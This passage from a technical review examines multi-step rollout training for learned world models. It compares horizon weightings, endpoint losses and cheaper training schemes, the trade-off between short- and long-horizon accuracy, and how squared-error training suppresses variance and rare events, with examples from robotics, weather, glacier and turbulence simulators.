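To test the weights alone, Zhao and colleagues used only the simulator for individual actions, again on TwoRoom, and trained it on five-step rollouts. Exponential weights gave 69% success, linear decay 62% and uniform weights 54%. The order fits the theory, but the test covered only one task, the one with the steepest decay for this simulator. The results have no error bars. The three random seeds behind each figure varied the test tasks and the planner's search, so they don't show how much success would vary if the simulator were retrained.

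The length of the training rollout mattered more than the weights. The success rate was 32% with one-step training, 69% with five steps and 37% with ten. If $\alpha$ stayed at its default of 0.5, the five extra steps in the ten-step loss received only 8% of the total weight. Steps with small weights can evidently still have a large effect, although variation between training runs could also explain part of the drop from 69% to 37%.

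Planning success is also an indirect measure of how good a simulator is for testing. Dual-WM's planner regularly restarts from new observations of the real environment, which removes accumulated error, but a simulated safety test has no such correction.

### The case for scoring only the endpoint

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, argued in August 2026 for attaching the loss directly to the distant prediction that the user wants. Their argument rests on the chain rule. The parameters $\theta$ affect the prediction at step $K$ through every prediction in the rollout, and the chain rule adds up these effects:

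$$\frac{\partial \hat s_K}{\partial\theta} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} J_{k\to K}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(\hat s_k,a_k)}{\partial\theta} .$$

The last factor is the direct effect of $\theta$ on one prediction, with that prediction's input held fixed. $J_{k\to K}$ is the product of the Jacobians of all the later steps, so it measures how much a small change in that prediction grows or shrinks by the end. If every step multiplies a change by 1.05, the first of 100 predictions has 125 times as much influence on the endpoint as the last. If the factor is 0.9, the first prediction has almost no influence.

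One-step training gives every prediction error equal weight. Li and colleagues conclude that this emphasizes the wrong predictions, and that the mismatch grows with the horizon. An endpoint loss backpropagated through the rollout weights each prediction correctly without requiring anyone to set the weights by hand.

The Jacobians determine how much each prediction affects a given error, while the horizon weights determine how much that error affects the loss. LoRe has both, and it reduces the weight of distant errors so that amplification doesn't make them dominate the loss. Li and colleagues instead use amplification to identify which predictions need to be most accurate. This is the main disagreement between the two papers, and neither tests it directly.

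A long chain of Jacobians can make the training signal explode or vanish. Li and colleagues avoid the chain with the Direct Prediction World Model (DPWM), which compresses the whole action sequence into one vector and uses it with the first observation to predict the endpoint in a single pass. Because DPWM makes no intermediate predictions, it has no product of Jacobians, so the chain-rule argument applies more to recursive simulators than to DPWM.

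DPWM's "endpoint" loss also resembles a weighted multi-step loss, because Li and colleagues draw the horizon $K$ at random for each training example, from 1 up to a maximum that is usually 100. Averaged over many examples, each horizon's weight is its probability of being drawn. They draw horizons either uniformly or log-uniformly. If log-uniform means a probability proportional to $1/K$, the weights with a maximum of five would be 0.44, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09, which is close to LoRe with $\alpha = 0.5$. With a maximum of 100, half of the draws would be for seven steps or fewer.

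Scoring a recursive simulator only at a fixed final step would be riskier, because errors at earlier steps could cancel. If the simulator multiplies the state by $\theta$ at each step, $\theta$ and $-\theta$ give the same second prediction, so a loss on the second step alone is the same for both.

The paper's most informative experiment retrained an existing model, ADM, which also predicts endpoints but processes the actions one at a time. The published version of ADM trains on horizons of up to three steps. The table shows squared errors for a simulated humanoid, in normalised units.

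| Model | Longest training horizon | Error at 1 step | 16 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 3 | 0.139 | 0.432 | 0.776 | 0.888 |
| ADM | 100 | 0.345 | 0.258 | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| DPWM | 100 | 0.270 | 0.239 | 0.266 | 0.323 |

Most of the improvement at 100 steps comes from longer training horizons, and the change of architecture adds a little more. But both versions of ADM predict endpoints, so comparing them supports training on long horizons and doesn't show that an endpoint loss is better than a weighted sum. The retrained ADM's one-step error also more than doubled, and both models trained on long horizons predicted 16 steps ahead more accurately than one step ahead.

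DPWM can produce a full trajectory by predicting each step separately from the same first observation. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, nothing forces these predictions to be consistent with each other. In a test for falls, DPWM could predict that the robot is on the floor at step 40 and upright at step 41. In a closed-loop test, an error would still affect later predictions, because the policy would choose its actions in response to the wrong prediction. Li and colleagues measured only prediction error and did not test control.

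### Cheaper ways to train on long horizons

Backpropagating through a rollout of $N$ steps requires running the model $N$ times and keeping the intermediate results of every run in memory to calculate the gradient. A 100-step rollout needs roughly 100 times the memory of a single step, which can rule out long rollouts for large simulators.

Perkins, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *HiRO-ACE*, use a cheaper scheme for ACE2S, a learned simulator of the global atmosphere that advances six hours at a time. For each batch of training data, they draw the length of the rollout at random:

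| Rollout length | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 12 steps | 20 steps (5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The simulator runs for the chosen number of steps, but the loss uses only the last prediction. Backpropagation covers only that last step, so memory use doesn't grow with rollout length. Rollouts average three steps, and a batch takes about three times as long as in one-step training.

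This method keeps only the final term of the chain-rule sum, so it has the same limitation as adding predicted states to the data. ACE2S learns to predict well from the kind of state its own rollouts produce, but the gradient contains no information about which earlier errors led to that state. The target also becomes less suitable as the rollout lengthens, because in this stage it comes from a physics simulation of the atmosphere, and ACE2S's weather may have drifted to a state that would be followed by different weather.

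Perkins and colleagues describe the probabilities as an empirical compromise between training compute, the realism of the simulated climate, and one-step accuracy. They compared ACE2S with ACE2, an earlier deterministic version that they trained on the same atmospheric data with a two-step squared-error loss. Over a ten-year run, nine years of which were also in the training data, ACE2S's errors in the average climate were 30 to 80% smaller for every predicted variable. But ACE2S also adds random noise to its predictions and uses a probabilistic loss, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the longer rollouts helped.

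Perkins and colleagues trained ACE2S with four random seeds, and one of the four resulting models had significantly larger climate errors than the others. If other simulators vary as much, a gap like the one between LoRe's 69% and 62% could come from chance in a single training run.

ACE2S's training is also a simple form of *curriculum*, in which a model starts with short rollouts and moves on to longer ones. The first stage used one-step predictions on 44 years of reconstructed historical weather, and the second used the mixed lengths. A curriculum avoids long rollouts from an untrained model, whose predictions would soon be meaningless. It also saves computing time, because most updates can use short rollouts. ACE2S's first stage had about four times as many updates as its second. However, the two stages used different data, so the results don't show whether the order of the lengths helped.

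Another way to avoid long chains of predictions is to give the model the horizon as an input. In *From Short Histories to Long Futures*, Liu and Rahnemoonfar (2026) did this for the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. Their network takes the current state of the ice and a number of months, and predicts the change in ice velocity and thickness over that period. It uses the same parameters for every horizon. Each training example starts from a state taken from a physics simulation, so no gradient has to pass through a chain of predictions.

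To forecast a long period, the method makes the longest jumps first and fills the gaps with shorter ones. Liu and Rahnemoonfar gave it the first five years of each test simulation and forecast the next 15. Adding a 15-month jump to the one-month step reduced the errors in thickness and both velocity components by 57 to 66%, and doubled the training time. Going from two horizons to five multiplied the training time by another 2.4 but reduced the errors by much less.

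The error in one component of velocity was 109 with a two-month jump, 71 with a 15-month jump and 85 with a 36-month jump. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the paper's final result for 15 months uses the same error figures as its comparison of jump lengths. The experiment changed the training and the forecasting procedure together. A 15-month jump needs only 12 predictions to cover 15 years, whereas the one-month model needs 180, and this alone could account for much of the improvement.

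The glacier has no agent acting on it, and the melt rate stays constant during each simulation. A simulator for testing a robot would have to take every action during the jump as input, as DPWM does. In a closed-loop test, the policy can't supply those actions in advance, so long jumps suit tests of a fixed plan better than tests of a policy that reacts.

The costs of the main schemes compare as follows:

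| Scheme | Model runs per example | Runs held in memory | What the gradient covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 1 | 1 | One prediction from a real state |
| Weighted loss with full backpropagation | $N$ | $N$ | All $N$ predictions and their effects on one another |
| Loss on the last step only, as in ACE2S | The length of the rollout, 3 on average | 1 | One prediction from a simulated state |
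| Direct prediction at a given horizon | 1 for each horizon | 1 | One jump from a real state |

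## When does accuracy at long horizons cost accuracy at short ones?

When Li and colleagues retrained a humanoid simulator on horizons of up to 100 steps, its error at 100 steps fell by more than half, but its one-step error more than doubled. Not every simulator has to make this trade-off, which arises when one set of parameters is used for several horizons and no available setting is best at all of them.

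### When one model is best at every horizon

Suppose that some setting of the parameters reproduces the environment exactly, that the recordings are unlimited, cover every situation and contain no measurement error, and that the loss rewards the correct probability for each next state. One-step training can then find the exact one-step distribution. The probability of a longer trajectory is a product of one-step probabilities:

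$$p(s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+H}\mid s_t,a_{t:t+H-1})=\prod_{h=1}^{H}p(s_{t+h}\mid s_{t+h-1},a_{t+h-1}).$$

If every factor is right, so is the product, and training on longer horizons has nothing to add.

Squared error trains a simulator to predict the average next state, but a rollout from that average can miss the average of the real rollouts. Suppose each state is the square of the last one plus zero-mean random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. From a state of 2, the average next state is 4, and the average state after that is $16+\sigma^2$. A simulator that predicts every one-step average correctly gives 4 and then 16, which is too low by $\sigma^2$. Training it on the second step would push its first prediction away from 4. This problem doesn't arise in linear systems, such as the examples below, because a rollout from the average state matches the average of the real rollouts.

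### A model too simple for the system

Consider a system in which each value depends on the last two:

$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.3\,x_{t-2} + \text{noise}.$$

A developer fits a simulator that predicts each value from only the one before it, $\hat x_t = \theta x_{t-1}$. A robot simulator that received the current joint angles but not the joint speeds would have the same defect, because it would leave out the earlier angles, which help to determine the speeds.

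The best $\theta$ depends on how strongly values one and two steps apart are correlated. Multiplying the equation by $x_{t-1}$ and averaging gives $\rho_1 = 0.5 + 0.3\rho_1$, so $\rho_1 = 0.714$. Doing the same with $x_{t-2}$ gives $\rho_2 = 0.5\rho_1 + 0.3 = 0.657$. The simulator predicts $\theta x$ after one step and $\theta^2 x$ after two, so its squared errors, as shares of the total variance, are

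$$E_1 = 1 - 2\rho_1\theta + \theta^2, \qquad E_2 = 1 - 2\rho_2\theta^2 + \theta^4 .$$

$E_1$ is smallest when $\theta = \rho_1$, and $E_2$ is smallest when $\theta^2 = \rho_2$.

| Simulator | $\theta$ | One-step error | Two-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first step | 0.714 | 0.490 | 0.590 |
| Trained on both steps, equal weights | 0.783 | 0.495 | 0.570 |
| Trained on the second step | 0.811 | 0.499 | 0.568 |
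| Uses both past values, with the true coefficients | | 0.446 | 0.557 |

When the model sees only one past value, any reduction in two-step error increases one-step error. Weighting the two horizons equally still achieves about nine-tenths of the possible two-step improvement with half of the increase in one-step error. But changing the weights only selects a compromise between the two errors, whereas adding the missing input reduces both and removes the trade-off.

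Fitting over longer horizons raises $\theta$ further, to 0.816 at three steps and towards 0.852 as the horizon grows. Ten steps after a disturbance, the one-step fit predicts that 3% of the original displacement remains on average, and the two-step fit predicts 12%. The true figure is 18%. If $x$ were the sideways lean of a robot, a tester using the one-step fit would see the simulated robot recover sooner than the real one would.

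The conflict also depends on making the two-step prediction by applying the one-step rule twice. If a developer instead fit a separate coefficient for each horizon, 0.714 for one step and 0.657 for two, each prediction would have the lowest error possible using only the latest value.

*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares single-step models with direct multi-step predictors for linear systems. When the model class contains the true dynamics, single-step models have the lowest prediction error given enough data. When part of the state is unobserved, direct multi-step predictors can have much less bias. Both results also hold when a controller uses the predictions in closed loop.

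The single-step model has an advantage because a target two steps ahead contains the random disturbances of both steps, which makes it noisier to learn from. In a system with $x_t = 0.5x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$, fitting the two-step coefficient directly gives an estimate with 75% more variance than squaring the one-step estimate. With a coefficient of 0.8, the increase is 14%. A developer who fits the two-step coefficient directly because they suspect the simulator is missing part of the state is accepting this extra variance in exchange for less bias.

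### Noisy and scarce data

Measurement noise can reverse that result. Benechehab and colleagues study a system that follows $s_{t+1} = \theta s_t$ exactly, while its sensors add noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each reading. The simulator has the right form, and the starting state $s$ is known. From one reading $o_1$ after one step, the estimate is $\hat\theta = o_1/s$. From one reading $o_2$ after two steps, it is $\hat\theta = \sqrt{o_2/s}$, provided that $\theta$ is positive. Their variances are

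$$\text{one step: } \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}, \qquad \text{two steps: approximately } \frac{\sigma^2}{4\theta^2 s^2}.$$

The two-step estimate has the lower variance if $\theta$ exceeds 0.5 and the noise is small. For each unit change in $\theta$, the state after one step changes by $s$, while the state after two steps, $\theta^2 s$, changes by $2\theta s$. When $\theta$ is above 0.5, the second change is larger, so the same amount of sensor noise causes a smaller error in the estimate. With $\theta = 0.78$, the standard deviation of the two-step estimate is 36% lower than that of the one-step estimate.

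The two-step estimate is too small on average, by about $\sigma^2/(8\theta^3s^2)$, because a square root rises less for a reading that is too high than it falls for one that is too low by the same amount. This bias is less than 0.003 and hardly matters if the noise is a tenth of the starting state. But it grows with the square of the noise, and Benechehab and colleagues found a large bias in simulations with stronger noise. Weighting the one-step and two-step losses equally gave lower variance than one-step training and no significant bias. With noisy data, some mixture of the two losses also gave the lowest one-step error, so training on a longer horizon improved accuracy at the short one.

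With enough data, both estimates would converge on the true $\theta$, but only because the example assumes the starting state is known exactly. In most recordings, the starting state is also a noisy reading. If noise makes up 10% of the variance of the readings, then with unlimited data one-step training settles on $0.90\,\theta$ and two-step training on about $0.95\,\theta$. The one-step model shrinks its prediction by 10% to allow for noise in its input. This is right for the first step, whose input came from a sensor, but a rollout repeats it at every later step, where the inputs are the model's own predictions. The simulator is again too simple for its data, because it ignores earlier readings that would help establish the true starting state.

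Short-horizon and long-horizon accuracy can conflict even when the simulator has the right form and the starting state is exact. Benechehab and colleagues also trained a two-parameter network on a nonlinear system of the same form. One-step error was lowest with all the loss weight on the first step, but the average of one-step and two-step error was lowest with 75% on it. An ideal fit would have minimized both, so the difference must come from limited, noisy data or from the optimizer stopping at a poor solution.

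The second explanation is plausible, because multi-step losses can have false minima. In the same linear system, without noise and with a true $\theta$ of 0.78, the loss has a second minimum near $\theta = -0.70$ if the first step has 10% of the weight. At that value, the simulator flips the sign of the state at every step. Gradient descent in small steps from any value below about $-0.08$ would end there. The false minimum disappears once the first step has more than about 23% of the weight, so putting some weight on early steps can help training even if the developer only cares about later ones.

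### Limited capacity

A network of fixed size may be unable to learn a complicated rule exactly, however much data it has. Couairon, Jacq and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Kastor* when choosing how far a simulator should jump at each prediction. They adapted Walrus, a network pretrained on many kinds of physical simulation, to ten two-dimensional datasets, including sound waves, shock fronts and convection. They compared jumps, or strides, of one, two, four and eight recorded frames.

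As with the long jumps in the glacier forecasts, longer strides leave fewer chances for error to accumulate, but the network has to learn a harder transition with the same number of parameters. On most of the datasets, a stride of one was best for the first few forecast frames, and longer strides were better for later ones.

The pattern has exceptions. At every lead time, long jumps were more accurate for a chemical reaction and single-frame steps were more accurate for a fluid full of self-propelled particles. Couairon and colleagues settled on a stride of four for eight datasets and a stride of one for the particles and for a convection simulation. They suspect that the recordings of those two already skip too much between frames. The particle dataset keeps one frame in every 625 steps of the original simulation, so even a stride of one is a large jump. They compared strides with their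 smallest network, and a larger one might lose less accuracy at short lead times.

Their remedy uses two networks. One makes the four-frame jumps, and the other, half the size of their full model, fills in the three frames between each pair of predictions. On most datasets, this gave lower errors beyond the first eight frames than predicting four frames at once with one network. Like other long jumps, the method is poorly suited to closed-loop tests, because the intermediate frames are generated too late for a policy to react to them.

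### A trade-off measured on a legged robot

Singh's November 2026 audit of the ANYmal simulator is the most careful measurement of the trade-off in a simulator built for training policies. The Robotic World Model trains on eight-step rollouts, which its developers claim works better than teacher forcing. Singh tested the claim on the recording they released, which contains ten 20-second episodes.

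Singh divided the ten episodes into five fixed pairs. For each pair, he trained simulators on the other eight episodes and tested them on the two left out. Each test episode provides two trajectories that don't overlap, each with 32 steps of history and 368 steps of forecast, for a total of 20 test trajectories. On each split, he trained three simulators with teacher forcing and three on rollouts, from different random seeds. All used the same network and 2,500 updates.

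Each value in the table is the error of a one-step method divided by the error of rollout training, so a value below 1 means the one-step method had the lower error. In the second row, the simulator makes a single prediction from each stretch of recording.

| Method compared with eight-step rollout training | 1 step | 24 steps (0.48 s) | 100 steps (2 s) | 368 steps (7.4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
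| Teacher forcing | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Training on one step only | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

A developer who checked only the next step would choose teacher forcing, which is the wrong method for a two-second test. By step 8, it was already worse than the other method on 19 of the 20 trajectories. From step 29, its error exceeded that of the no-change baseline.

After two seconds, joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees in the teacher-forced simulators and 3.4 degrees in the rollout-trained ones. Over a walk of 1.5 metres, the teacher-forced simulators misplaced the robot by 0.84 metres and the rollout-trained ones by 0.51 metres. Both position errors were larger than the 0.45 metres that came from assuming the robot kept its last measured velocity.

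The evidence that rollout training improves accuracy at long horizons is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces accuracy at one step. At 368 steps, rollout training was more accurate on all ten episodes, which would happen with a probability of about 0.002 if the two methods were equally good. At one step, teacher forcing was clearly more accurate on average over 300 short stretches of recording, but on only six of the ten episodes.

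Singh reached this result on the third attempt. He first tested the claim at eight steps, and it passed, but he had treated overlapping trajectories as independent. When he repeated the test on independent trajectories, the data were inconclusive, and he withdrew the result. He then committed to a rule for 368 steps before running the new experiments. That horizon was not a lucky choice, because *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an earlier preprint from the same project, shows the ratio between the two errors rising steadily with the horizon up to 368 steps, where the curve ends.

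The training horizon also changed how the simulators treated small disturbances. Singh trained three simulators at each of five horizons and measured their growth rates:

| Steps in each training rollout | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per second | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |

A small error more than triples over two seconds at a growth rate of +0.61 per second, but shrinks to about 6% of its original size at −1.38. Rollout training exposes the network to its own errors, and here the network learned to damp them.

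Damping can explain a loss of one-step accuracy. A network that shrinks differences between its inputs also shrinks real differences between robot states, and a one-step test on recorded states contains only real differences. The simulators trained on 32-step rollouts fit this explanation. In a separate comparison of training settings, they had the highest one-step error, 0.10, and the lowest error at 100 steps, 0.19. That comparison used only four test trajectories, too few to establish which setting is best.

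Longer training horizons can reduce damping as well as increase it. In the example with two past values, the longer horizon raised $\theta$ from 0.714 to 0.811, which made disturbances last longer. This corrected the long-run behaviour of the one-step fit, in which disturbances faded too quickly. On the robot, the longer horizon corrected a one-step fit that amplified them too much.

Scarce data is the most likely cause of the conflict on the ANYmal. Eight episodes provide 7,991 transitions, 0.13% of the six million that the original developers report using, to train a network with about 1.4 million weights. One-step errors on so few states are weak evidence of how the network behaves on nearby states. The audit doesn't isolate this cause, since it did not repeat the comparison with different amounts of data. It does make insufficient training a less likely explanation, because after four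 times as many updates, teacher forcing was still better than rollout training at one step and worse at 100 with every seed. The extra updates reduced the error at 100 steps from 0.576 to 0.464 for teacher forcing and from 0.251 to 0.181 for rollout training.

One exception is the developers' own released simulator, which has low errors even though its growth rate is +0.70 per second, higher than the average for Singh's one-step simulators. It learned from about 750 times as much data, so it may be accurate enough not to need damping. But it may also have trained on the test trajectories.

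The other exception is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a design that combines a deterministic memory with a random hidden state. Singh trained five pairs of simulators in each of three other designs. For a plain feed-forward network and a Transformer, the order reversed in all five pairs. For the RSSM, teacher forcing was more accurate at one step and no worse at 100 steps in all five pairs. These simulators are weak evidence either way, because Singh did not tune them, and at 368 steps none beat a constant forecast of the average state in the training data.

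The audit's ratios shouldn't be applied to other robots. Singh worked alone, with help from AI tools, and no other group has reproduced the results. All the experiments ran in simulation, and the robot only trots on flat ground, so test episodes differ from training episodes mainly in the commanded speed and direction. The audit also examines the simulators' uncertainty estimates and the policies trained inside them, which are separate issues.

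### When the best training window depends on lead time

The same conflict appears in simulators of much slower systems. Liu and Rahnemoonfar (*COGENT*, 2026) returned to their simulations of the Pine Island Glacier with a network that learns a continuous rate of change. It evolves an internal representation forward in time and never takes its own predictions of the ice as input. Given the recent history up to month 60, it forecast months 61 to 240. The errors below combine ice velocity and thickness.

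| Longest training window (months) | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error over the whole forecast | 226.9 | 101.8 | 61.0 | 35.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Error in the final month | 369.9 | 210.4 | 141.3 | 79.7 | 70.7 | 56.8 |

Lengthening the window up to 120 months reduces both the error over the whole forecast and the error in the final month. Beyond 120 months, the final-month error keeps falling but the error over the whole forecast barely changes, because longer windows then reduce error in late months and increase it in early ones. Among the three longest windows, the 120-month window was best in the first and middle thirds of the forecast, and the 180-month window was best in the last third.

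The size of the late improvement is uncertain. In the last third, the 180-month window had an error of 51.6. For the 120-month window, the paper reports an error of 60.6 in one comparison and 55.5 in another that appears to use the same model. The longer window's error is therefore either 15% or 7% lower, and the paper doesn't report how much either figure would vary if the network were retrained.

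Longer windows also reduce the number of training examples. With six months of history, a 240-month simulation has 115 possible starting points for a 120-month window but only 55 for a 180-month window. Liu and Rahnemoonfar also drew the length of each training rollout with a probability proportional to that length, so early months had little influence on their own. The loss of early accuracy could come from fewer examples, this sampling method, or both.

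Even with the same loss and network, the best time to stop training can depend on the horizon. *HERO* (2026) compares versions of a simulator saved at different points in one training run, each over a 200-step rollout. Later versions were not always better, and the ranking changed with the number of rollout steps. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest one-step error may therefore discard one that is better for long runs.

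Training on longer rollouts doesn't always visibly reduce short-horizon accuracy. *Autoregressive long-horizon prediction of plasma edge dynamics* (2025) compares simulators of the plasma at the edge of a fusion device, trained on rollouts of different lengths. All of them remained accurate over the first 50 to 100 steps, and the one trained on 100-step rollouts was the most accurate on conditions absent from the training data. On the training trajectories, though, the one trained on ten-step rollouts was best. Measuring accuracy at step 50 could also miss a small loss in the first few steps, since on the ANYmal robot teacher forcing was no longer more accurate by step 8.

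Training for longer horizons can make a simulator worse for planning even as its measured prediction error falls. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained simulators for five control tasks, using a loss that weighted every predicted step equally, and then planned with them. As the training horizon grew, the average error over half a second kept falling. But planning worked best with training horizons of three to five steps, and very long ones lowered the reward on two tasks, spinning an object with a finger and catching a ball in a cup. No simulator they trained was good enough to control the fifth task, a humanoid. A possible reason for the lower rewards, which Lutter and colleagues did not test, is that the planner, like Dual-WM's, keeps restarting from real observations. It therefore depends heavily on the first few predictions,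 and an average over half a second can hide a loss of accuracy in them. Benechehab and colleagues blame equal weights for similar failures in earlier work, but on noise-free data their own ten-step loss, with weights chosen for accuracy, also led to worse policies than one-step training.

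## What happens when training reaches past the point where the future can be predicted?

Training on a distant horizon means comparing the simulator's prediction with the one future in the recording. This is a reasonable test for a slow-moving glacier under a constant melt rate, even over 15 years. Today's weather measurements, however, are compatible with many different futures a few weeks ahead, so a simulator can give each of them the right probability and still predict one that didn't occur.

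### The predictability limit

In a chaotic or random system, the future state gradually becomes independent of the present one. A system with a single variable shows how:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \text{noise}.$$

The noise has variance 0.19, which keeps the long-run variance of $x$ at 1, because $0.9^2 + 0.19 = 1$. If $x$ is 2 now, its expected value is 1.8 after one step, 0.70 after ten and 0.24 after 20. The standard deviation of the possible outcomes at those steps is 0.44, 0.94 and 0.99. After 20 steps, someone who knows the starting value can predict $x$ only slightly better than someone who knows just the long-run average and variance.

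A chaotic system such as Lorenz-63 reaches the same point without any noise, because small uncertainties about the present grow.

The limit on prediction applies to individual trajectories. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but meteorologists know fairly well how often July days there exceed 35 degrees. A tester who wants to know how often a robot will fall, rather than when, also needs frequencies more than trajectories.

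### Why squared error removes spread

Suppose a simulator has to predict the roll of a fair die. A perfect simulator rolls its own die, and its average squared error is 5.8. A simulator that always predicts 3.5 has a lower average squared error, 2.9, even though no die shows 3.5 and this simulator never produces a six.

Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, proves a general version of this. Let $x_h$ be the real state and $\hat x_h$ the simulated one, $h$ steps after the same start. Let $m_h$ and $\hat m_h$ be their averages over all the futures possible from that start, and let $V_h$ and $\hat V_h$ be the variances of those futures. Averaged over many starts, the squared error is

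$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat x_h-x_h\|^2=\mathbb E\,\|\hat m_h-m_h\|^2+\mathbb E\,[\hat V_h]+\mathbb E\,[V_h].$$

The loss has no term for correlation between the real and simulated futures, because the simulator's random numbers are independent of whatever drove the real system. Training can't change the real variance $V_h$, but it can reduce the simulated variance $\hat V_h$, which only adds to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when $\hat V_h$ is zero, however variable the real system is. As the horizon grows, the real average $m_h$ also approaches the same long-run value from every starting point. Training at long horizons therefore favours simulators whose rollouts all end near that value.

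A deterministic simulator can still lose variability through the error of the mean, even though it has no random spread. Its single prediction replaces $\hat m_h$, so the loss falls if every rollout settles towards the long-run average. The simulator uses the same parameters at every step, so damping that makes it settle by step 100 also affects step 1.

Replacing squared error with another distance doesn't help. Brolly extends the result, under mild conditions, to any loss that compares one predicted state with one recorded state, although the rollouts may then settle at a median instead of the mean. Adding a penalty for missing fine detail can change where they settle but doesn't stop them from settling. The result describes the limit of very long horizons, but a real training window also includes short horizons, where accurate motion lowers the loss. Only an experiment can therefore show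 how much variability a given simulator loses.

The system with one variable shows the penalty at full strength. Let the simulator be $\hat x_{t+1} = 0.9\,\hat x_t + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is random with variance 1 and training has to choose $\sigma$. The simulated mean is always right, so the squared error after $h$ steps is

$$(1-0.81^h)\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{0.19}\right).$$

This is lowest at $\sigma = 0$, although the true $\sigma^2$ is 0.19. The correct simulator has exactly twice the squared error of the one with no noise, or $\sqrt 2$ times the error after taking the square root. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen et al., 2024) credits Cecil Leith with deriving the same factor for weather forecasts in 1974.

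In this example, squared error favours $\sigma = 0$ at every horizon, including a single step, because each step adds new noise. Returning to one-step training would therefore not restore the spread. In a chaotic system without noise, by contrast, the next state has one correct value, and a simulator that follows the true rule will predict it. Squared error then favours removing variability only at long horizons, where small errors have grown to the size of the system's normal variation and a constant forecast scores better than the true rule.

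### Rare events go first

With $\sigma = 0$, the simulator only multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step. If many rollouts start from typical states, their standard deviation after 20 steps is 0.12 instead of 1. Suppose that $x$ is a robot's sideways lean and that the robot falls when $x$ exceeds 2. The real system is above 2 about 2.3% of the time. For the simulator to be above 2 at step 20, it would have to start more than 16 standard deviations above the average, which practically never happens. A simulated robot that starts with a lean below 2 never falls.

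A simulator that keeps some of its spread can still badly undercount rare events. The table applies to a simulator with the right average and a bell-shaped distribution, whose only error is too little spread.

| Simulated spread (true value 1) | Time above 2 | Time above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 32 in a million |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 4 in a million |
| 0.71 | 0.23% | 8 in a billion |

In the last row, the simulator loses half the variance, which makes the moderate event ten times too rare and the extreme one about 4,000 times too rare. Running it more times only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

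### Evidence from simulated turbulence

Brolly tested the theory on a simulation of ocean-like turbulence in a square 1,000 kilometres wide. A version with 1,024 grid points along each side stood in for the real system. The simulator under test had 64 points along each side, too few to resolve the smallest eddies, and a neural network corrected it at every two-hour step. Many arrangements of small eddies are consistent with the same coarse state, so the coarse future is partly random even though the fine simulation is deterministic.

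Brolly trained deterministic and stochastic networks on 100 years of simulated data, with training windows from two hours to 100 days. The deterministic networks minimised the distance between the predicted and recorded states at each step. The stochastic networks had the same design but also took random numbers as input, and Brolly scored several of their rollouts together as a distribution. Each network then had to run on its own for 100 simulated years.

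Brolly mainly measured how well each simulator divided kinetic energy between large and small scales. The error was the squared logarithm of the ratio of simulated to true energy, averaged over all scales. It was 0.229 without a network, 0.056 with the best deterministic network and 0.0037 with the best stochastic one, which means the energy at a typical scale was wrong by a factor of roughly 1.6, 1.3 and 1.06 respectively. The deterministic simulator had too little energy at scales below about 25 kilometres, and its flow looked too smooth.

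The results also depended on the training window, as the theory predicts. The deterministic networks did best with a window of about 24 days, and longer windows made the flow smoother again. The stochastic networks kept improving as the window grew, then levelled off. Even with noise, the window had to be long enough to keep the simulator stable. Simulators with stochastic networks became unstable when the window was shorter than two days, and those with deterministic networks when it was shorter than four.

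Brolly attributes the improvement solely to the probabilistic training objective, but the stochastic networks had a random input as well as a different loss. The proposition suggests that a random input alone would fail, since squared error would train the network to ignore it, but Brolly does not report testing this. The evaluation covers forecasts up to 30 days ahead and the division of energy between scales. It does not count extreme events, so it does not show whether the stochastic simulator produces violent eddies as often as it should.

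### Blurred weather forecasts

Weather forecasters had run into this problem several years earlier. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe a learned model from Google DeepMind that predicts the global weather six hours at a time. They trained it to minimize squared error, first over one step and eventually over 12, or three days. Versions trained on more steps were generally more accurate at long horizons and less accurate at short ones. Their forecasts were also blurrier. GraphCast's predictions varied too little at short and medium wavelengths, and the shortfall grew with the horizon.

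Blurring can lower a forecast's squared error. A sharp forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is wrong both there and where the storm actually occurs, so a faint smear across the whole region has a lower squared error. To measure this effect, Lam and colleagues fitted a filter that blurred the forecasts at each horizon by whatever amount minimised their squared error. The filter generally began to help only beyond the horizon on which a model had trained. Up to that horizon, the model had already learned to blur by about the best amount.

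Models trained on more steps were still more accurate after filtering, so blurring doesn't explain all of the improvement from longer training. Some of the remaining advantage could also come from blurring, because the filter treats every place on Earth alike, whereas a network can blur uncertain areas and leave coastlines and mountains sharp.

Brenowitz and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, tested the effect on a different weather model, which they trained on rollouts of one to 11 six-hour steps. To measure its spread, they compared nine forecasts for the same moment that started 12 hours apart. Longer training rollouts substantially reduced the error of single forecasts. But the nine forecasts also became more alike for a given level of error, and a score for the group as a whole improved much less. Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that any model that makes better single forecasts at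 long horizons does so by artificially reducing variance, and will underestimate the chances of unlikely events. Their measurements support the claim about variance for the model they trained. They infer the claim about unlikely events from the reduced spread, without counting such events.

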